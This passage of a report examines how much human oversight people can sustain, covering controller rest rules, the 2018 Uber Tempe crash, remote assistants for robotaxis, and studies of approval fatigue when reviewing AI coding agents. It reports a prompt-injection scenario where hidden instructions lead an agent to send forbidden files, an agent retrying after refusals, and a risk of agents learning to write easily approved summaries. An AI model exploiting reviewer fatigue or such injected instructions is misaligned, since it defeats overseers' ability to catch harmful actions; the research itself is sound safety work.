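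A limit on hours would stop this at some point. The 54-hour average at nuclear plants would allow the first step but not the second. Longer rest can also make the shortage worse at first. When the FAA ordered it in 2024, the controllers' union, NATCA, warned that the new breaks would open gaps in the schedule and that filling them with compulsory overtime would only add to fatigue, according to AVweb's *FAA announces revised air traffic controller rest guidelines*. The union was right if traffic stayed the same, because somebody would have to work the hours that others spent resting. The FAA's later promise to reduce traffic answered that objection, which makes the decision to cut rest time instead more disappointing.

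Regulators still have good reasons to allow exceptions. Aircraft already in the air have to land, and cutting off a region's electricity during a storm can be more dangerous than relying on tired operators for a few days. Managers under pressure may also quietly ignore a rule that allows no exceptions, as Skyguide's managers did, whereas a waiver at least leaves a record of who decided and why.

This argument gets weaker the longer an exception lasts. A waiver might cover a few hours, while the NRC's option for staff kept on site would last up to 60 days and the controllers' pause lasts a year. A storm ends on its own, but a staff shortage continues until the employer trains more people or takes on less work. An employer that can legally operate short-staffed for a year has less reason to do either.

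The FAA took on a record 2,235 trainees in the 2026 fiscal year, according to *FAA, NATCA Agree To 2.8% Controller Pay Increase* (Ryan, 2026). Trainees usually need years to qualify, and the certified controllers who teach them on the job must fit the training into schedules that are already short-staffed. Under its pay agreement with NATCA, the controllers' union, the FAA will give priority to transfers to the facilities with the worst shortages, and local managers and union representatives will draw up scheduling guidelines based on expected traffic. A month before the deal, more than 400 people who identified themselves as controllers warned that the aviation system was at a breaking point, according to *Hundreds of air traffic controllers come out against FAA and NATCA* (Giaritelli, 2026). They weren't a random sample, so the number doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree.

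## Safety drivers and remote supervisors of automated vehicles

The safety drivers and remote assistants of self-driving cars are the closest existing case of employees paid to supervise an AI system in real time. The companies that test these cars have largely decided for themselves how many to employ and how long each one watches. They have mostly not faced limits like those at nuclear plants, where a manager has to document a reason for keeping a tired operator on shift.

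### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber employed an operator to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and take over if the software failed. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

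The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but it classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path. Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking for one second, both to guard against false alarms and to let the operator take control. After that second, the software would brake hard only if hard braking could still prevent a collision, and by then it was too late. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking, partly because the two systems' radars interfered with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the Volvo system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

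The operator was therefore the last safeguard. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, because a new tablet made the notes easier to enter and having one person per car let the company run more test cars. The NTSB concluded that this increased the demands on the driver, who had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The change also removed a colleague who might have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road.

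The work was monotonous. The car followed an 11.2-mile loop that the operator had already completed 73 times in autonomous mode. That night it had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, long enough for the vigilance decrement to set in. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. Uber required a break of at least 20 minutes only after four and a half hours of driving.

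A camera recorded the operator throughout, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings unless someone reported a problem. Uber still caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

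The NTSB ruled out fatigue and found that the driver's experience and knowledge of the system played no part in the crash. She therefore had two of the four guarantees that night, rest and competence, although Uber had no proper fatigue policy. But the company had cut the crew from two people to one, and it relied on that person to keep watching the road even though the car rarely needed help.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the car. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak supervision of testing and Herzberg's crossing the road while impaired by drugs.

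It made six recommendations. It asked the federal road safety agency to require safety reports from companies that test on public roads, and to check whether their plans include adequate monitoring of operators. It asked Arizona to require companies to apply for permission to test and to submit a plan for managing inattention, which experts would evaluate. It asked the national association of state motor vehicle agencies to urge other states to do the same, and it asked Uber to finish building a safety management system. It did not recommend a minimum crew or a limit on time at the wheel.

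When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited each person to four hours a shift in the driver's seat, with a break after two hours. New cameras sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds.

A prosecutor decided in March 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber, according to WAMC's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car* (2019). Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). She had deliberately watched a programme while in charge of the car, so the case is a poor example of an innocent person taking the blame. It is still striking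 that only the person nearest the failure faced charges, since Uber had removed her colleague, disabled Volvo's automatic braking and seldom checked its recordings.

### What a remote assistant can do

Driverless cars on public roads no longer have anyone in the driver's seat. When the software can't determine what to do, it sends a request to a person in an office. Seven American companies described this work in letters to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026.

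There are two jobs that are easy to confuse. Under the definitions in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice, and the software does the driving. (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.)

Nearly all of the companies said they use only assistants. When a Motional car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area, for example, it stops and sends the assistant a description of the scene and a proposed plan. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another path, and the car proceeds only if its own sensors indicate that the way is clear. Simpler requests include checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty. Aurora (2026), which bought Uber's self-driving unit and now runs driverless trucks, said its staff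 can't steer, brake or accelerate a truck, and that a truck will find a safe place to pull over if no one answers its request.

As a last resort, Tesla's remote staff can take over a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo, the largest American operator, has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company said it had never used the tool outside training.

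An assistant responds when a car requests help, whereas the operator in Tempe was supposed to watch the car and decide when to step in. According to Waymo's letter, each request goes to whichever qualified person in a shared pool is free, replies take seconds on average, and the software resolves most of its requests before anyone answers. This avoids long periods of uneventful monitoring, but the assistant sees only the problems that the software detects. Uber's system in 2018 was wrong about Herzberg and couldn't detect its error, so a car using it might never have requested help.

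The companies also stressed that their cars reject unsafe advice. Senator Edward J. Markey's office disputes this in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), citing an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information. A car can refuse a path that would hit a cyclist because its sensors can detect the cyclist, but it is less able to reject a wrong answer when it requested help with something it couldn't work out.

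Remote assistants also could not rescue a car from most emergencies. Johnsen and Park (2025) reviewed lessons from aviation, shipping and other industries in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, and found that people can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. The driverless companies have therefore designed their cars to avoid collisions and stop safely without help. They claim, in effect, that their cars are like the plants the NRC's Part 53 treats as self-reliant, whereas the safety of Uber's car in Tempe depended on the person in the seat.

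### How many vehicles each person supports

Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) gives the clearest published figure. On 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any one time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per person. The number on the road per assistant was probably lower, because some cars are always charging or under repair. But the 70 also include a team that deals with collisions, police and towing.

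In November 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise, which General Motors has since closed, said it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. It also said that each car was receiving remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time.

Multiplying those two Cruise numbers gives the share of time an assistant is busy, which neither number gives alone. An assistant is busy 30 percent of the time with 15 cars that each need help 2 percent of the time, and 80 percent of the time with 20 cars that each need it 4 percent of the time. Waymo has published a ratio but treats how often its cars request help as a trade secret, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their assistants intervene.

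Waymo's ratio of 70 assistants on duty to 3,000 cars is a poor measure of how often the cars need help. The cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles an hour for each assistant on duty. Suppose assistants are busy 70 percent of the time, the level at which EUROCONTROL counts an air traffic controller as overloaded. If a request takes 30 seconds, each assistant handles 84 an hour, which works out to one request about every four miles. If a request takes five minutes, there is one about every 40 miles.

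Robotics researchers have a formula for the number of machines one person can handle, which they call fan-out. Michael Goodrich, Dan Olsen and colleagues at Brigham Young University developed it in the early 2000s:

vehicles per person = (time a vehicle runs unattended ÷ time each interaction takes) + 1

If a car runs for 30 minutes between requests and each request takes one minute, the answer is 30 ÷ 1 + 1 = 31. While the assistant helps one car, the other 30 drive on. The result changes quickly with either number:

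| Time between requests | 30 seconds each | 1 minute each | 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 61 | 31 | 7 |
| 2 hours | 241 | 121 | 25 |

These figures are upper limits, because they assume that the assistant never pauses and that each request arrives just as the last one ends. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later included the time vehicles spend waiting for attention, which gives lower figures.

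At 70 percent of the load in the 31-car example, one assistant would handle 21 cars. If requests come at random and vary in length as calls to a call centre do, about six in ten will find the assistant already busy. The average wait will be about a minute and a half, longer than the help itself takes. If ten assistants share 210 cars at the same ratio, fewer than one request in five has to wait, and the average wait is a few seconds. Waymo's shared pool is therefore an advantage, and a small company that copied its ratio would give much worse service.

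But pooling works only if the cars need help at different times. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road, adding to the congestion. The average request rate on ordinary days would not have predicted this backlog.

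Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its assistants are in real time. If necessary, it calls in more of them, moves work to another centre or reduces the number of cars available to passengers, much as an air traffic manager might. It didn't tell Markey what level of activity triggers these steps.

### Working conditions without a common rule

The letters describe quite different working conditions:

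- Aurora's staff work 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating between three and four days a week, which averages 42 hours.
- May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, and asks assistants before each shift whether they are rested.
- Tesla allows at most five days of work in a row, with about seven and a half hours a day at the desk.
- Waymo lets people leave the pool whenever they feel tired, and retrains everyone every six months.

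Most of these policies would fit well within the nuclear limits on hours. May Mobility's break rule is much stricter than the two hours a controller may work without a break. However, the companies described these policies themselves, to a critical senator, and can change them at any time. Outside checks are rare, although the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme in 2025 against an industry best-practice guide. According to Markey's office, no federal standards govern remote assistance.

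### Rules in Germany, the United Kingdom and California

Germany legislated first, with 2021 amendments to its Road Traffic Act that allow driverless vehicles in approved areas if a person called the "technical supervisor" is responsible for them. When the vehicle can't continue, it proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor decides whether to approve it. The supervisor must also be able to switch off the automated driving, and must contact the passengers without delay once the vehicle has stopped itself in a safe state. Nobody has to watch the vehicle continuously. A separate ordinance has allowed remote driving on a trial basis since December 2025.

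Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company, licensed as an operator, to detect and deal with problems during journeys when nobody on board is responsible for the vehicle. The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies whose 2022 report led to the Act, expected the operator's staff to respond to alerts rather than watch the road. The Act leaves most of the detail to later regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots from spring 2026.

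California changed its automated vehicle rules on 28 April 2026 (California Assembly Transportation Committee, 2026). The DMV rewrote its definition of a remote assistant after companies complained that the proposed duties didn't match industry standards (California DMV, *Final Statement of Reasons*, 2026). California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text Article 3.8* sets the same requirements for remote staff in commercial services as in tests.

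| | Germany | United Kingdom | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | Under the 2022 ordinance, an engineering degree or technician's certificate, a driving licence for the type of vehicle and training by the manufacturer | The company must be reputable, financially sound and competent; the Act sets none for individual staff | Licensing qualifications, permits and training |
| Number of staff | No ratio | No ratio in the Act | No ratio in the DMV's summary |
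| Hours | General working time law | General working time law | Not in the DMV's summary |
| Location | May be away from the vehicle | Left to regulations and licences | Not in the DMV's summary |
| Response time | "Without delay" | Left to regulations and licences | 30 seconds for emergency services' calls |

The California entries on staff come from the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Particle News' *California Lets Police Ticket Driverless Cars, Clears Testing for Autonomous Trucks* gives the 30-second figure and a two-minute limit for acting on an official order to clear an area.

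Of the four guarantees, competence gets by far the most attention. Germany's requirement is the strictest, perhaps too strict, since an engineering degree doesn't obviously help someone judge whether a car should pass a parked lorry. California's also applies to individual staff, while Britain's Act so far requires competence only of the company. Location matters for competence because about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold local driving licences. Markey's office objects to this and to the longer signal delay, which Waymo gives as 250 milliseconds one way, compared with 150 from its American centres. The objection to the licences is stronger, because an extra tenth of a second matters little when the whole exchange takes several seconds and the car is still driving itself.

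Rest gets much less attention. Germany's general working-time law normally caps the working day at ten hours and requires 11 hours off between shifts. British workers have the same daily rest but can opt out of the 48-hour limit on their average working week. Both laws were written to protect workers rather than passengers.

None of the three sets a number of staff or a limit on workload. A fixed ratio of staff to cars would be a poor rule, for the reasons the fan-out formula shows, and would soon be out of date as the software improved. California's 30-second limit is a better model, though it covers only calls from the emergency services. Whatever the size of its fleet, a company can meet such a limit only by having enough people free when the calls come, and a regulator can check the phone records without learning any trade secrets. If the limit had also applied to the cars' own requests,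 the backlog in San Francisco would have breached it. A limit on those requests would also need a check on accuracy, since staff could meet it by guessing the answer to a car's question, such as one about a school bus.

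## How much AI work one person can check

The driverless car companies won't say how often their cars ask for help, so outsiders can't tell how hard the remote assistants work. There is more evidence about office workers who check AI agents, most of it about software developers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale. A coding agent writes and runs programs on its own and may ask permission before a risky step. The developer then does much the same job as the insurance company's reviewer, except that the developer owns the work and wants it finished.

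### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, long asked users by default to approve each command before it ran. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts and warned of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported a rate of 97 percent.

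An approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are paying attention. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, an attentive reviewer would also approve 97. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, which is more informative because it shows that they do push back on some requests. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts switched off. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people approve commands without checking them.

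Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work between one stop and the next), compared with 5 percent for new users.

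Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions probably differ from those who give up after ten. An agent that runs without prompts may also work for longer at a time, which gives people more chances to interrupt it. Most interruptions may not involve danger. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of cases), and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself sorted the reasons into these categories.

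Approval also rises with experience among people who review finished code. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten changes that AI agents proposed to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Between the first tenth of reviews and the last, it rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, while the number of comments on particular lines of code fell by 22 percent.

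Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' changes didn't get smaller either. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits the pattern best, but they didn't measure code quality. The agents received updates during the period, and better code would also earn more approvals and need fewer comments.

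*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent continued with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

Some of these approvals lead to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Some reports involved both. These numbers don't show how often review fails, because people have little reason to report damage they prevented.

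### What workers say about fatigue

The largest survey, by Boston Consulting Group, covered 1,488 full-time workers in the United States. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, reports that people whose AI work needed close oversight put 14 percent more mental effort into their work. They also reported 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload. Workers said that using up to three AI tools made them more productive, but using four or more made them less productive.

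Researchers use "brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. According to UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business*, 14 percent of workers said they had experienced it, and they reported 39 percent more major errors than workers who had not. The people most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026).

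The survey relied on self-reports and questioned people only once, so it can't show that oversight caused the fatigue. Someone may use five AI tools because their job is chaotic, and be exhausted for the same reason. A consultancy that advises companies on introducing AI also benefits if those companies think they are doing it badly. Still, the survey is better evidence than anecdotes that many people who do this work find it tiring.

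*ParallelPilot* (2026), a smaller study, describes this overload among 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once. They missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and they lost track of which session was working on which feature. Sixteen developers then tried a tool that helps with these problems and felt they could comfortably supervise more sessions. This finding is also self-reported, and feeling in control is a poor guide to how many errors someone catches.

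*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 participants as they oversaw agents that wrote code. Their confidence was about the same on every task, but the number of defects they found varied widely. They ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new way of displaying an agent's work. Participants found errors faster with it and became more confident, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. Reviewers may therefore sincerely tell an employer that they are coping when they are missing errors.

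### Experiments on missed errors

In the largest experiment on whether people catch dangerous actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the response. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

Anthropic reports that testers refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, while its automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers blocked only six that the check had let through. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

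This is the most direct evidence that checking gets worse with volume, but it has several weaknesses. Each person saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may already have been faster clickers. Participants were also working on a project that wasn't theirs and may have assumed that nothing could break. The company that ran the test sells the automatic check. Even so, only 17 percent of people who had seen few prompts caught the dangerous command, and fatigue can't explain much of that low rate.

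A smaller experiment suggests that people need more time and more evidence. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests. In one scenario, the user wants the agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the file's history shows that the request breaks the user's rule.

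Each volunteer used one of four screens to make 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. The workload column shows the plain average of the six NASA-TLX ratings.

| What the screen showed | Median time per decision | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 16 seconds | 55% | 92% | 27 |
| Also the exact details of the action | 23 seconds | 43% | 90% | 32 |
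| Also the user's rule and a log of every step | 39 seconds | 33% | 88% | 44 |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 33 seconds | 24% | 86% | 43 |

People shown the full facts approved far fewer unsafe requests than those shown the short description, but they took at least twice as long and found the work more demanding. The difference between the two fullest screens could be due to chance. Because the screens showed different information, the experiment can't separate the effect of time from that of information.

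The volunteers also had an easier job than a real reviewer. Half of the requests were unsafe, which gave them good reason to be suspicious, and 12 decisions were too few to tire them. They still approved a quarter of the unsafe requests, so a reviewer who sees one unsafe request in a thousand will probably approve a larger share of the unsafe ones.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns the idea that checking gets worse with volume into a formula:

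reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − capacity))

Reliability is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, load is the number of actions reviewed so far, and capacity is the number a reviewer can handle before tiring. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25. Each further action lowers reliability by two percentage points, so it is 0.5 at the 50th action and reaches its floor of 0.2 at the 65th.

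Turan applied this curve to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Software gave each action a risk score. Actions that scored above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically. Lowering the threshold sends more actions to the reviewer, so fewer dangerous ones run unreviewed, but the reviewer tires sooner.

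| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when all were sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, sending the reviewer more actions made the system less safe. At a capacity of 25, about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions (42 percent) got through when the reviewer was sent 64 percent of all actions, and about 47 (57 percent) got through when the reviewer was sent all of them.

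Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and says so. The result depends on this assumption, because a reviewer who never tired would catch everything and the safest policy would be to send every action. The curve also doesn't include recovery, so a break would have no effect in the model. If the dangerous actions arrived evenly through the 125, the formula implies that a reviewer who was sent all of them would miss about 52 percent rather than 57.

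Turan used personal judgment to decide which actions counted as dangerous. When three AI-simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk labelled the same list, they agreed only moderately.

The results from Anthropic's testers give some support to the downward slope in Turan's model but not to its starting point. The model assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, while the testers caught about one dangerous command in six even early on. I would use the model to think about what happens as a queue grows, but I wouldn't treat its percentages as forecasts. Turan proposes a study that would fit the curve to real reviewers.

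### A staffing estimate

Even a tireless reviewer has a limited number of minutes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are costly, states the limit as an inequality:

number of outputs to review × time per review ≤ reviewer time available

If the left side is larger, either some outputs go unreviewed or each gets less time than it needs. Review capacity is the number of escalations a person or team can check properly in a given time.

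Suppose the insurance company grows until its agents produce 2,000 escalations a day, seven days a week, and each takes three minutes to check properly. Checking them all would take 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours, a day.

Suppose an eight-hour shift leaves six hours at the queue after meals, breaks and meetings, and the reviewer is busy for 70 percent of that time, EUROCONTROL's limit for controllers. Each shift then provides 4.2 hours of checking, enough for 84 escalations. To cover 100 hours of checking a day, the company needs 24 reviewers (100 ÷ 4.2 = 23.8), or 168 shifts a week. If each employee works 4.5 shifts a week on average, after holidays, sickness and training, the company has to employ about 38 people.

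Every number here is invented, and the answer moves a lot when they change:

| What changes | Hours of checking a day | Reviewers a day | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 24 | 38 |
| Each check takes 1 minute | 33 | 8 | 13 |
| Each check takes 10 minutes | 333 | 80 | 125 |
| A shift provides only 3 hours of checking | 100 | 34 | 53 |
| Two people check every escalation | 200 | 48 | 75 |
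| Nobody checks more than 25 a shift | 100 | 80 | 125 |
| The agents escalate 500 a day | 25 | 6 | 10 |

The row with 25 escalations a shift shows the result if Turan's curve is correct and a night's sleep resets it. A reviewer with that capacity who checked 84 would catch about 62 percent of the dangerous ones over the shift, even with three minutes for each. To keep reviewers within their capacity, the company would have to more than triple its staff.

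The inequality also limits the time per escalation once the number of reviewers is set. If the company puts three reviewers on the queue each day, they have 12.6 hours between them, or about 23 seconds per escalation. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved 43 percent of unsafe requests at that speed. A manager who decides how many reviewers to hire is therefore also deciding how carefully they check, probably without realizing it.

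The estimate is for an average day, but escalations arrive in bursts. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, treats escalations as a queue with a fixed number of operators, much like the requests from driverless cars. Even if the operators keep up, their review is useless when the average wait is longer than the time available to reverse the action. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight becoming overloaded faster than people can intervene as one of the ways systems of many agents fail.

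*SARC* draws two conclusions that suit the insurance company well. Whoever writes a rule about what the agents must escalate should first count the people who will answer, and the system must treat an action as refused if no operator is free in time. If unanswered requests are refused, a shortage of reviewers delays payments, much as a shortage of controllers delays flights, and managers would soon notice.

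### Escalating less

The smallest staff in the table is 10 people, down from 38, because the agents escalate 500 actions instead of 2,000. Whether this is safe depends on which 1,500 actions the company stops checking.

Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study caught 45 percent of unsafe requests at about 16 seconds per request, and a slower group caught 76 percent at about 33 seconds. For the same reviewer hours, a company could check every escalation quickly or half of them at the slower pace. By a rough calculation, if software picks the half, the slower pace catches more as long as that half contains over 59 percent of the unsafe requests, because 0.59 × 76 = 45. A half picked at random would contain 50 percent, so the software only needs to be somewhat better than chance. The comparison slightly favors the slower pace, since the slower group also saw a better screen.

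In a less encouraging experiment, giving people fewer actions to check did not help them catch more of the improper ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. One group approved or refused all 18 actions and blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching ones. For another group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten, which included all seven overreaching ones. That group blocked 53.9 percent.

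People with almost half as many prompts were no better at refusing the bad ones, even though seven in ten of their prompts were now bad. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, such as always asking before the assistant spends money. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who decided on everything, mostly because they chose "ask" for 81 percent of their rules and then said yes when the assistant asked. Every group reported a high sense of control.

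Participants spent about two minutes making decisions, too little time for anyone to tire, so the experiment can't test the main argument for escalating less. Yan also decided what counted as overreach, and many participants may have wanted the extra help, since 88 percent of those who decided on every action let the assistant phone the airport. Some recruits for the rules group joined after random assignment had ended. The experiment still suggests that cutting the number of prompts doesn't make people more sceptical of the ones that remain.

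Anthropic has gone furthest in practice. In August 2026 it began making its automatic check the default for most subscribers to Claude Code. The check looks at each action that could do real damage. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. In an earlier test by Anthropic, the check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic advised against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

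An insurance company could have software check every payment and people check the ones it flags. Bad payments would be more common in the reviewers' queue, which should help reviewers catch them, since people miss more of what they rarely see. But any forged letter that got past the software would reach the bank without anyone having looked at it. To find out how often this happens, the company would have to send reviewers a random sample of the payments the software passed.

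### Shifts, rotation, breaks and separate roles

Besides planting errors and protecting reviewers' skills, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi ask employers to organise the work itself differently. The table applies their main proposals to the insurance company:

| Measure | What the company would do | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts | Divide long or high-stakes oversight among several people | Limits on hours in nuclear plants and aviation |
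| Rotation | Move reviewers between the queue and claims they settle without AI | Yu and colleagues recommend rotation but haven't tried it |
| Enforced breaks | Close the queue to a reviewer after a set time | Breaks restored the performance of Mackworth's volunteers, but in one simulation they only made baggage screeners less distressed |
| Role assignment | Choose reviewers who know claims well enough to judge them | Licensing of operators and pilots |
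| Role separation | Keep reviewers out of the team that gains when payments go out | None from trials |
| Incentives | Stop rewarding reviewers for speed, and reward careful refusals | None from trials |

Nobody seems to have run a trial of any of these measures on people who oversee AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues took them from research on automation and human-computer interaction, and call for researchers to evaluate them. Researchers have instead tested software changes on people who check agents: better screens, fewer prompts and automatic checks. In Boston Consulting Group's survey, workers whose managers trained and supported them in using AI reported less brain fry, but that is a correlation, and good managers probably help in other ways too.

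Role separation looks the most promising to me because it can remove the incentive to approve, which breaks can't. A developer who approves a command gets a working program sooner, and this may explain part of the 97 percent. Most of the evidence about AI oversight comes from people in this position, so it may overstate how readily a separate reviewer would approve commands. However, a reviewer with a target of 200 escalations a day also has an incentive to approve quickly.

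Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to watch for signs that checking has become a formality, such as reviews that get shorter while approvals stay high, or reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. To judge care from review times, the company would need to measure only how long the reviewer has the case open, leaving out the time it spends waiting. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time from a change's submission to its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5 while the comments dwindled, most likely because changes waited longer in the queue.

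Signs of reviewer fatigue matter for the agents as well as the staff. If a developer trains an agent on people's approvals, a tired reviewer's "yes" counts as evidence of good work, and the agent may learn to write summaries that are easy to approve without careful checking. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

These measures also require more staff. If the company gave its reviewers the airport screeners' pattern of 20 minutes on and 10 off, their time at the queue would fall from six hours per shift to four, and their checking time from 4.2 hours to 2.8. The company would need 56 employees instead of 38. It could offset some of the increase by having reviewers settle claims by hand during the ten minutes, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, though a claim that takes half an hour wouldn't fit. Longer blocks would make room for such claims,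 with about an hour at the queue followed by half an hour on a claim, but someone would have to test whether reviewers still catch errors by the end of the hour.

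## What the law asks of employers of AI overseers

No law requires the insurance company to employ 38 reviewers, 56, or any other number. The European Union has gone furthest in regulating the people who oversee AI, but its rules mostly cover what overseers know and what they can do to the system. They contain very little on how many overseers an employer needs, how much each may handle, or how long each may work.

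The EU's AI Act may not cover the company's reviewer. Its oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, which are either safety components of certain regulated products or systems for uses listed in Annex III. The list includes hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not the payment of small claims. Under the Act, the company could probably run its agents without a reviewer. Adding a reviewer also doesn't take a hiring system out of the high-risk category. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a condition of compliance that doesn't affect a system's classification.

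### What the AI Act requires

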